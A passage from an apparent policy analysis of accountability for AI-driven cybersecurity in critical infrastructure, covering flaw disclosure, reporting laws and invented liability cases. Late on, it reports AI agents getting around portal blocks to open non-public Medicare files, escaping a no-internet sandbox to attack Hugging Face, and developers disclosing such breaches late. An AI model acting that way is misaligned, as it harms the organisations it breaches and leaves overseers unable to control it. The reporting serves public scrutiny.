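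FERC's 2026 audits found a similar problem unrelated to AI. In two cases, an unregistered parent company or a shared contractor controlled power stations for several registered operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, although together they met the criteria for medium impact, Ampyx Cyber reports. FERC could correct this through the operators because they had hired or belonged to the controlling company. But a rural hospital has no such connection to the maker of an AI model that finds a flaw in its patient monitors.

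There is a good reason to keep these duties on operators. The grid has to survive an attack whether it comes from Mythos, an open-weight model or a human expert, and a standard that isn't tied to particular tools will not go out of date when the tools change. A defender of the present system could argue that it therefore does not need to cover developers. That argument is weaker when it comes to speed, because a developer's release can shorten the time operators have to patch, and the operators' regulators have no say over the release date. The present system also does not help an operator that could meet its duties more easily with a model it cannot get.

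### The case for letting operators decide

If operators have to answer for the result, perhaps they should have the final say. Wang (2026) makes this case for organisations in general in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, and includes infrastructure operators among his examples. He argues that the organisation using the AI should decide whether each important action may go ahead, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. The alternative is to give the developer the last word because it understands the model's dangers best, but he warns that this produces "authority without consequence".

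If an AI system proposes to change a setting at a substation, the developer sees a command that looks harmless or suspicious, but the power company knows whether the line supplies a hospital, whether a crew is working on it and how fast engineers could undo the change. Wang's examples are from office work, such as altering a live payment system or granting a contractor emergency access, but the reasoning applies at least as well to the substation.

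Wang considers the objection that some organisations will decide badly, and answers that developers can set minimum safeguards for everyone but that no uniform rule can settle whether one hospital's disclosure or one factory's change is acceptable. He also considers the objection that users cannot see a model's hidden faults, and replies that developers should disclose more. Both replies assume that the organisation has people who can use the information, as a large bank does. A water utility with two technicians may simply approve whatever the AI recommends, which would make its final authority only formal.

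He would still leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model, or giving anyone access to dangerous tools, to the developer or another "upstream authority". When an action raises both a general danger and a local one, he wants both the upstream authority and the local operator to agree. Under his argument, a power company could decide whether Mythos may scan a turbine controller during a heatwave, but it would have no right to access Mythos.

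Wang acknowledges that he may be biased because he is close to a particular system for recording and approving AI actions, which his paper favours. His evidence that organisations want this authority comes mainly from policy documents and surveys. In an IBM survey, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That shows a mismatch between control and responsibility, but not that more control would improve the chiefs' decisions.

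His argument also treats the operator as the one who bears the consequences, but an infrastructure operator bears only part of them. A power company may lose revenue and pay a fine after a blackout, and regulators sometimes let it recover costs from customers. A patient whose ventilator runs on a battery faces a much worse risk. If bearing the consequences gives someone a claim to decide, patients and customers have a claim too, and an operator needs to answer to a body that represents them.

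### Staff who use AI without permission

An operator's authority over AI also has little effect if it does not know where its staff are using AI. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO interviewed 32 senior people from 27 Australian operators, ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. Only one operator, which had blocked unapproved AI tools early, reported no unapproved use. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff were using unapproved tools.

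Most of this was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and writing some code. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and another had a privacy breach when someone shared code containing personal information. Interviewees saw no malice and described the harm so far as minor. They reported no unapproved AI agents acting on their own and no use in safety-critical control. Some said their most sensitive systems were tightly restricted.

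The interviews were with managers, who may not know what field crews do on their own phones and have some reason to play down problems. Even so, the findings give reason to doubt that operators already exercise careful authority over AI. Some administrators could install tools without approval, and vendors switched on AI features in approved software before security teams had assessed them. Blocking everything might not help, because staff can photograph a screen or use a personal device that the operator can't monitor. Many operators preferred to monitor use and offer an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, although some staff kept using public tools.

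### Operators and their regulators against the five tests

Sector regulators have a clear claim to authority when a legislature has given them the job, as Congress did with FERC. The claim is much weaker when a regulator stretches an old law to cover a new danger, as the EPA and the FCC did. Both had sensible aims but retreated within a year. Operators' authority varies more. In many places, residents can vote out the board of a municipal water utility, while shareholders choose the board of a private power company, whose customers usually cannot switch to another network. None of these bodies has a mandate to decide who may use an AI model.

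Operators and their regulators know things about infrastructure that neither Anthropic nor the NSA can easily learn. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure promotes itself on this basis, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Its acting chief executive credits its nearly 50 member companies, drawn from six sectors, with "unique operational expertise". He is promoting his members, and the ones named in the article are large power companies such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, but his claim is fair about pumps and breakers. That expertise does not extend to judging an AI model. FERC's auditors could check who had approved Copilot's access, but nothing in the published findings suggests that they tested what Copilot might do with it.

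Money also limits competence. A private power company can ask its state commission to let it charge customers for better security. A hospital has to pay for security from the same budget as its nurses, and a town council may have to raise water bills. Some of the Australian interviewees had spending plans fixed for four or five years, so an operator that did not foresee Mythos when it made its last plan may have to wait for the next one to fund a response.

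Closeness to industry is the greatest concern at NERC, because the companies that a standard will bind also draft it and vote on it. Control-room engineers are likely to notice when a rule would make operations less safe, and a company is more likely to follow a rule that its own staff helped to write. But a two-thirds vote also lets companies weaken or delay expensive requirements, and large utilities can spare more people for drafting teams than rural cooperatives can. The main protection is FERC's power to set a deadline, and in July FERC decided that NERC's voluntary schedule for data centres was not reliable enough. A water body on the same model would depend on the EPA being as willing to press it for action.

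The power sector explains its rules fairly well. Anyone can read a draft standard, comment on it and see FERC's explanation for approving it, which is much more than the public gets under Executive Order 14409. However, FERC's audits are not public, and since 2020 NERC and FERC have kept the details of cyber violations confidential to avoid guiding attackers. A town therefore can't find out whether its power company has followed the standards, even though it can read them.

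A company that objects to a NERC penalty can appeal to FERC and then to a federal court. The public has less recourse. People can comment on a standard or speak at a hearing about electricity prices, and a patient can complain to the Office for Civil Rights about a hospital's security but cannot sue under HIPAA. The office can investigate and fine a careless hospital, but it has no power to ask an AI developer why a careful hospital could not get a model that would have found its security flaw.

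## Who is told about a software flaw and who has to fix it

Suppose a researcher with access to Mythos finds a flaw in a patient monitor's software. The report has to reach the manufacturer, sometimes through a coordinating body, and the manufacturer's patch then has to reach the hospitals. In the United States, few of the people involved have a legal duty to pass on what they know or to act on it.

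| Who has the information | Who else knows | Freedom to stay silent | Duty to act | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Perhaps nobody | Broad | Usually only the finder's own policy | Checking that the flaw is real |
| Vendor or open-source maintainer | The finder | Broad, until the finder publishes | Little in US law, except for makers of new medical devices | Writing and testing a patch |
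| Coordinating body | The finder and vendor | It normally keeps details private while the vendor works | It can press for a repair but not order one | Sorting reports and removing duplicates |
| Operator | Anyone, after publication | Broad for flaws, narrower for attacks in some sectors | Depends on the sector | Testing the patch and waiting for a shutdown |

### Finders and the backlog of unreported flaws

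Security researchers normally follow a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows a fixed time for a patch, and then publishes the details. The private period keeps attackers from learning of the flaw, and the deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring the report. The usual wait before publication has been 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, as Anthropic explained in a May update on Glasswing.

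The custom is voluntary, and intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, at their discretion and under responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). Under the terms as reported, a bank that finds a flaw in software that hospitals also use may warn others but does not have to.

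By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The company's public dashboard does not show how many of those 10,000 the partners have fixed, because it covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source software. For that search, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on 2 November:

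| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. That left roughly 28,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. Many may be false alarms or duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws also remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. A disclosure deadline does not shorten this delay because it starts running only when the vendor gets the report.

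Anthropic gives outsiders a way to check some of this later. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches the published one. But the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records, so a hash alone does not prove how long the company has known about a flaw.

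### Maintainers who cannot keep up

By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from Anthropic and patched 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, but unpatched reports had tripled to almost 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, and others may describe flaws that do not exist. Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws by late May, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, Techzine reported.

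Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of hashes, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates. The comparison is unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By Garrity's count, about 4% of reported flaws have been fixed, compared with 12% by Anthropic's. The article does not explain the difference, and Anthropic had not replied when the article was published.

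Maintainers also have to do more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. That is much worse than the 94% that outside firms confirmed. But one project cannot establish the general rate, and it is unclear whether those firms had reviewed his reports.

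An open-source volunteer usually has no legal duty to hospitals that depend on the code. Commercial vendors have contracts to honor and reputations to protect, but American law rarely gives them a deadline for patching a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, is stricter. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and from December 2027 they must also fix flaws without delay.

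Organizations that find software flaws are shortening the deadlines they set for fixing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, used to allow 90 days for a patch and another 30 for users to install it. In November it dropped the extra 30. From February 2027 it will publish flaws after 60 days, and from January 2028 after 30, even if no patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting on 1 January 2027. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

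Both organisations argue that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret during a long wait. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* (2026), vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would give attackers details of unfixed flaws. They also warned that they might have to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones from other people, and that some vendors could stop trying altogether. The phased schedule partly addresses the concern about unfixed flaws, but not the one about priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reported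 that Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to update, including software in critical infrastructure. This exception matters because a pump manufacturer may write a patch within 30 days, but a plant that uses the pump may be unable to install it until it shuts down in spring.

### From a patch to a protected network

Even a finished patch can take weeks to reach operators. Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher, reported a Linux flaw that let attackers take over some servers without logging in. The main Linux project released a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their users, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to an earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

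For those two weeks, attackers could study the public fix, while a hospital running Red Hat had to rely on workarounds such as switching off a network feature. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the relevant type of connection, and saw scans that seemed to target the flaw. Hackaday reported no known mass exploitation.

Operators also have to work out which patches matter. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in its November release, compared with about 100 a month the year before. The US standards agency NIST adds information to public flaw records to help users judge the flaws. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reported that NIST can no longer do this for every flaw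 and gives priority to those that attackers have used or that affect federal or critical software.

By mid-November, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited included about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026. A small water utility could sensibly start with those, although CISA adds a flaw to the list only after somebody has used it in an attack.

Operators' duties to install patches vary. CISA can set deadlines for civilian federal agencies and gave them three days to patch a recent OpenSSH flaw. NERC's standards give a power company 35 days to assess a new patch for its more important grid systems and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk. A small water utility generally has no federal deadline.

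### What Gold Eagle can and cannot do

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it, in voluntary cooperation with AI developers, open-source groups and infrastructure operators. The government did not name these partners at the launch, according to Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026).

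From CISA's description, as summarised by Mondaq and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a report goes through these steps:

1. A finder submits a flaw that AI helped to discover.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the report is valid and whether somebody has already submitted the same flaw.
3. A qualifying report opens a case in VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure with vendors.
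4. Gold Eagle helps decide which repairs are most urgent and passes the validated information to vendors, agencies and operators.

The clearinghouse supplements the existing system, and people can still report flaws found by traditional methods directly through VINCE. CISA has not explained in these accounts what evidence makes a report valid or how it ranks a flaw in a hospital system against one in a bank.

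Gold Eagle cannot order a repair because an executive order cannot give CISA powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. The White House (2026) said the programme uses the government's "existing authorities and resources". Reporting to it is also voluntary, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. If CISA warned a manufacturer that a flaw exposes dozens of water utilities, the manufacturer could still delay the patch. Banks may feel more pressure to cooperate. Their regulators may eventually expect them to take part or at least consider Gold Eagle's warnings, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). But that pressure would come from the regulators' existing powers.

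At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. CISA announced the tool for processing AI-assisted reports in August. Neither announcement, as published or reported, gave the number of flaws confirmed or repaired, so there is no public basis for judging the White House's claim of unprecedented speed and scale.

The security consultant Jacob Krell thinks Gold Eagle may be addressing the wrong bottleneck. He argues in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that repairs need. He also points out that federal agencies already miss CISA's mandatory deadlines. His criticism is fair for a power station waiting for its next shutdown, but less so for maintainers. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's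 ledger were duplicates, and a clearinghouse that removed such reports early would save maintainers work.

### What operators have to report

Operators often learn about an attack before anyone else, and a prompt warning can protect others that use the same equipment. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (known as CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) encourages them to share such information. The Act protects companies from certain lawsuits over monitoring their networks and sharing threat information, and from antitrust claims when they share it with one another. It also exempts what they share from public-records laws and preserves their trade secrets, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act does not require anyone to share a warning or act on one.

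Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods, and it lapsed in October 2025 and again in early 2026. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul has held up a separate long-term renewal because of concerns about free speech. Industry groups wrote in July that the administration itself had said Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

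The groups have an interest in keeping those protections, and there is little evidence that sharing collapses without them. The lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But it lasted only about six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the Act. A permanent lapse could make their lawyers more cautious.

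Another law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will make some reports compulsory. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, about 316,000 organisations would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, after missing several deadlines. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the review was still going on in November and that the rule will probably take effect in early 2027.

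Until then, private operators don't have to report to CISA, although some have to report to their own regulators. Even afterwards, a utility that finds an unpatched flaw before anyone exploits it generally won't have to report it under CIRCIA, which covers incidents.

On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed ways for infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", CNA reported from an administration statement. The task force also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The reported statement did not specify which legal consequences the government might remove.

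### Immunity and the incentive to repair

Suppose attackers enter a hospital's network through a flaw that the hospital's managers had known about for six months. If the hospital reports the attack quickly, CISA can warn other hospitals. But the report could also help a regulator fine the hospital or patients sue it, so its lawyers may advise saying as little as possible. Immunity would make reporting safer, but if it also covered the six months of inaction, the hospital would have one less reason to patch its systems.

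Liability can also discourage operators from looking for flaws. A water utility that uses AI to scan its network gets a written list of weaknesses, which a claimant could later use to show that the utility knew about them. Courts can reduce this effect by treating a failure to scan as careless, but a small utility might still think it is safer not to scan.

The law can avoid much of this conflict by protecting the report without excusing the conduct it describes, which is roughly CIRCIA's approach. Claimants will not be able to use the required report as evidence, but they can still seek the hospital's ordinary records. Those records may show the same six months of inaction, so the hospital has less protection than full immunity would give it. As another compromise, NERC treats power companies more leniently when they report their own violations.

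For flaws that nobody has yet exploited, Congress could let an operator that reported a flaw keep its protection only if it installs a patch within a set time or, when no patch exists, isolates the equipment or monitors it more closely. A two-person water utility could meet that condition while waiting for the manufacturer's patch. The manufacturer should not get the same protection for leaving the flaw unrepaired, since it is usually the only one that can write the patch.

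## The accountability gap, tested on cases

An AI developer does not have to explain to anyone why it refused a hospital access to a model. Whether this is an accountability failure depends on how one defines the term.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an agency or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A power company, for example, must show auditors how it protects its control systems and can be fined for violations.

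The consequences can be informal, and Bovens includes bad publicity and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum if parliament can act on her findings. The actor may also take on the duty to account voluntarily, for example by agreeing to an audit. Developers can therefore be accountable without a statute.

Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody might examine it. Anyone can read Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws, but a hospital cannot make the company explain the figures. Consulting people in advance does not count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Bovens's later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A conscientious developer may have the virtue, but without the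 mechanism nobody can do much if the developer stops being conscientious.

An accountability gap exists when those who control a risk do not answer to the people who bear it, and those who do answer to them lack control. This differs from a regulatory gap, which is the absence of a rule. The EU AI Act filled a regulatory gap by giving the European Commission power over developers, but a hospital that a developer turned away still has nowhere to complain. An accountability gap also differs from a capability gap, such as a small water utility's lack of staff to use Mythos. Even with enough staff, the utility would have no say over who else got the model.

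The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns may do something its makers could not have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* raises the legal version of this problem and concludes that no one can yet say who is liable. But a duty to explain does not depend on blame. A dog's owner can reasonably be required to explain a bite she did not foresee, and a company that runs an AI agent is in a similar position.

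### Who controls the risk and who pays

The table shows roughly how control, explanation, payment and harm are divided at present. The details vary by country and sector.

| | What it controls | What it must explain, and to whom | What others can make it pay | What harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Access to the model, its safeguards and its release date | Its handling of large-scale risks, to the European Commission and some US states; its service, to customers under contract | Fines under those laws and limited contract damages | Lost sales and reputation |
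| Government | Export orders, pressure on developers, and which flaws it keeps secret | Its policies, to legislators, courts and voters at home | Very little, because of immunity | Political damage and attacks on its own networks |
| Vendor | The product's code and the patch | Product faults, to customers and, for some products, a regulator | Contract damages, usually capped, and compensation for some injuries | Repair costs and lost customers |
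| Operator | How it sets up its systems and when it installs patches | Its security and its failures, to its sector regulator and owners | Fines, repairs and some damages | Interrupted service and lost revenue |
| Public | Its votes and some of its purchases | Nothing | Higher bills and taxes | Illness, and loss of power, water or medical care |

Official advice to operators reflects the same division. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that every large organisation make a named executive accountable for the risk from attackers who use AI. This is sensible because somebody has to make sure staff install patches. But that executive cannot delay a model's release or obtain a model the developer withholds.

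### An invented water utility

Suppose a water utility serves 40,000 people and has two technicians. It asks an AI developer for access to a restricted model that can test its control network. The developer refuses because the utility has no qualified testing team. Five months later, an attacker gets in through an unknown flaw in the software that controls the pumps. The town has no safe tap water for four days, and several residents become seriously ill. Investigators then run the model on the software, and it finds the flaw in an afternoon.

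Several parties could have prevented this. The vendor could have found the flaw, and only the vendor could have written a patch. The developer could have accepted the application, given the vendor the model or directed the utility to an approved contractor. The utility could have kept the pump controls off the internet, and a regulator could have required that if the law had set such a standard.

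The residents get sick. The utility pays for emergency repairs and bottled water, and probably recovers much of the cost by raising residents' water bills. The vendor may owe the utility a limited sum under their contract. The developer pays nothing, and probably nobody asks it about the refusal.

The refusal may still have been correct, because a two-person utility might have left the login exposed or failed to act on the findings. The utility may also have been able to protect itself without the model. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government entities that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix the basics they have long neglected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. If disconnecting the pump controls would have stopped the attack, the utility is mostly at fault, and it does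 have to answer for that.

The accountability gap therefore covers only the developer's part in the loss, in particular whether anyone considered sending a contractor when the utility could not run the model itself. Nobody with the power to demand an answer will ask the developer that question. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "establishing facts and assigning causality" in accountability. But the investigation of the pumps may never reach the rejected application.

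Giving the utility an AI tool would raise a different question about who pays. If the tool made an automatic repair that shut down the treatment plant, the utility would normally be responsible. In *A Harder Target*, the newsletter writer geomastery argues that the Australian government should accept liability if it asks small operators to use such tools, because the operators did not choose the risk and cannot price it. The government would then pay for the consequences of its own decision, at least where the tool made the mistake.

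### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of internal testing. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around this. It opened both public and non-public files.

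Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had seen patient records. The portal was an old system separate from Medicare, and ministers called the impact minor. The incident is therefore a better test of how a developer explains a breach than of who pays for serious harm.

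Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, make it possible to follow the warning almost day by day.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
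| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the breach and at least four more to report it. It had an earlier opportunity to report it when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

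The government was not entirely open either, and the Australian public was the last to find out. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. There was a case for secrecy because other systems might have had the same flaw, but the portal itself had by then been offline for three days.

#### The October hearing

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney about the incident, which the committee's chair called "utterly unacceptable". Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it should give a warning even when it had only partial information. He agreed that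 Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. OpenAI explained itself to a forum that could question and judge it, and it faced bad publicity and the prospect of new laws as consequences. But OpenAI decided whether and when to send the email that made the hearing possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying victims was at their own discretion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

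There have been no formal consequences. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, although the victim, a government agency, could have reported one. HeadTopics wrote that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked about it.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not report incidents quickly. One recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prosecutors would not have to prove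 that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would deal with much of Matthias's problem. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report until then. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

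#### Other breaches by developers' agents

Medicare was one of many victims. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. The best-known attack, in July, was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, OpenAI's agents concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution to their test, so they got out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. By OpenAI's later account, it identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

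Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, a claim outsiders cannot check. CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

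In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the July attack had exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. She was writing two months before the Medicare breach became public. In both cases the harm came from internal testing, which rules about releasing models to customers do not fully cover.

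### A defensive model withdrawn by government order

Suppose a Danish electricity company has used an American AI model for two months to search its network for flaws. The company has found 30 flaws and repaired 12. The US government then orders the developer to cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026. The company can no longer check whether its repairs work. Two weeks later an attacker uses one of the remaining 18 flaws to cause a blackout.

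Danish authorities can ask the company why it left the flaw open, and can fine it. The developer can reply that it obeyed a binding order. The American officials who made the decision may have to explain it to Congress, but not to the Danish company or its customers, whom Congress does not represent.

The order could still have been justified. If the model had a serious weakness that attackers were about to use, withdrawing it might have prevented many blackouts, even if it contributed to one. But nobody could judge that without evidence from the government, which does not have to show Denmark any. The company may also be partly at fault, because operators that rely on a single American model have had reason to arrange an alternative since June 2026.

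A decision-maker may reconsider sooner when it bears some of the harm itself. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, many of them were already using it, according to American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough*. After the release of Mythos, the White House began developing guidance that could let agencies get around the restriction. The new model's value was probably the main reason, but the government was also a frustrated user and, unlike the Danish company, could change the rule.

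### What civil liability would reach

A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, answer questions in front of a judge and pay for harm. It therefore meets Bovens's full definition of accountability, even without a specialist regulator. The difficulty in these cases is finding a legal claim that can succeed.

#### Contracts

Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue under it. The water utility had no contract with the developer, so it cannot sue under one over the refusal. The Danish company has a contract, but business software contracts commonly limit a supplier's liability to about a year's fees, exclude lost profits and allow the supplier to suspend the service when the law requires it. If the company paid €200,000 a year and the blackout cost €50 million, even a successful claim might recover only about 0.4 per cent of that cost.

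#### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. English and American courts rarely hold anyone liable for failing to help a stranger. The water utility could reply that the developer had increased the danger to the utility, but this is a weak argument unless the attacker used the developer's model.

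A developer whose own agent breaks into a computer system is in a much weaker position, because it ran the agent and, since July 2026, can hardly claim that such a breakout is unforeseeable. Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. ImmuniWeb's *OpenAI breach puts every AI agent deployer on notice* quotes a warning that testing security with the most advanced models could lead to extremely high legal costs. ImmuniWeb sells security services, but the warning seems fair if an agent damages something valuable. In the Medicare case, the measurable loss was mainly staff time, which would hardly justify a long lawsuit.

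Negligence law can also apply to the operator and vendor. A court might find that the water utility was careless to leave its pump controls connected to the internet, though many American public bodies have partial immunity or limits on damages.

#### Causation when many models could find the flaw

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. To blame the refusal, the water utility would have to show that it would have found the flaw, that the vendor would have patched it and that its technicians would have installed the patch, all before the attack. Suppose the chances of these steps were 80%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. The chance of avoiding the attack would then be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. A court that requires the utility to show that it would more likely than not have avoided the attack would reject the claim, even though a 24%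 chance of avoiding it matters a lot to the town.

A claim against the developer of a model that helped an attacker has a different weakness. Investigators may not know which model the attacker used. Even if they do, the developer can argue that three other models, one of them free to download, would have found the same flaw. This defence gets stronger as rival models improve.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that a plaintiff must identify who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug although she could not identify whose product her mother had taken. Each maker could be liable in proportion to its market share. But those companies had sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in their capabilities and safeguards, and a developer with good safeguards could fairly object to paying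 for harm caused by a careless rival's model. Market share would also be a poor measure of blame, since attackers may prefer an open-weight model that earns its developer nothing.

#### Government immunity

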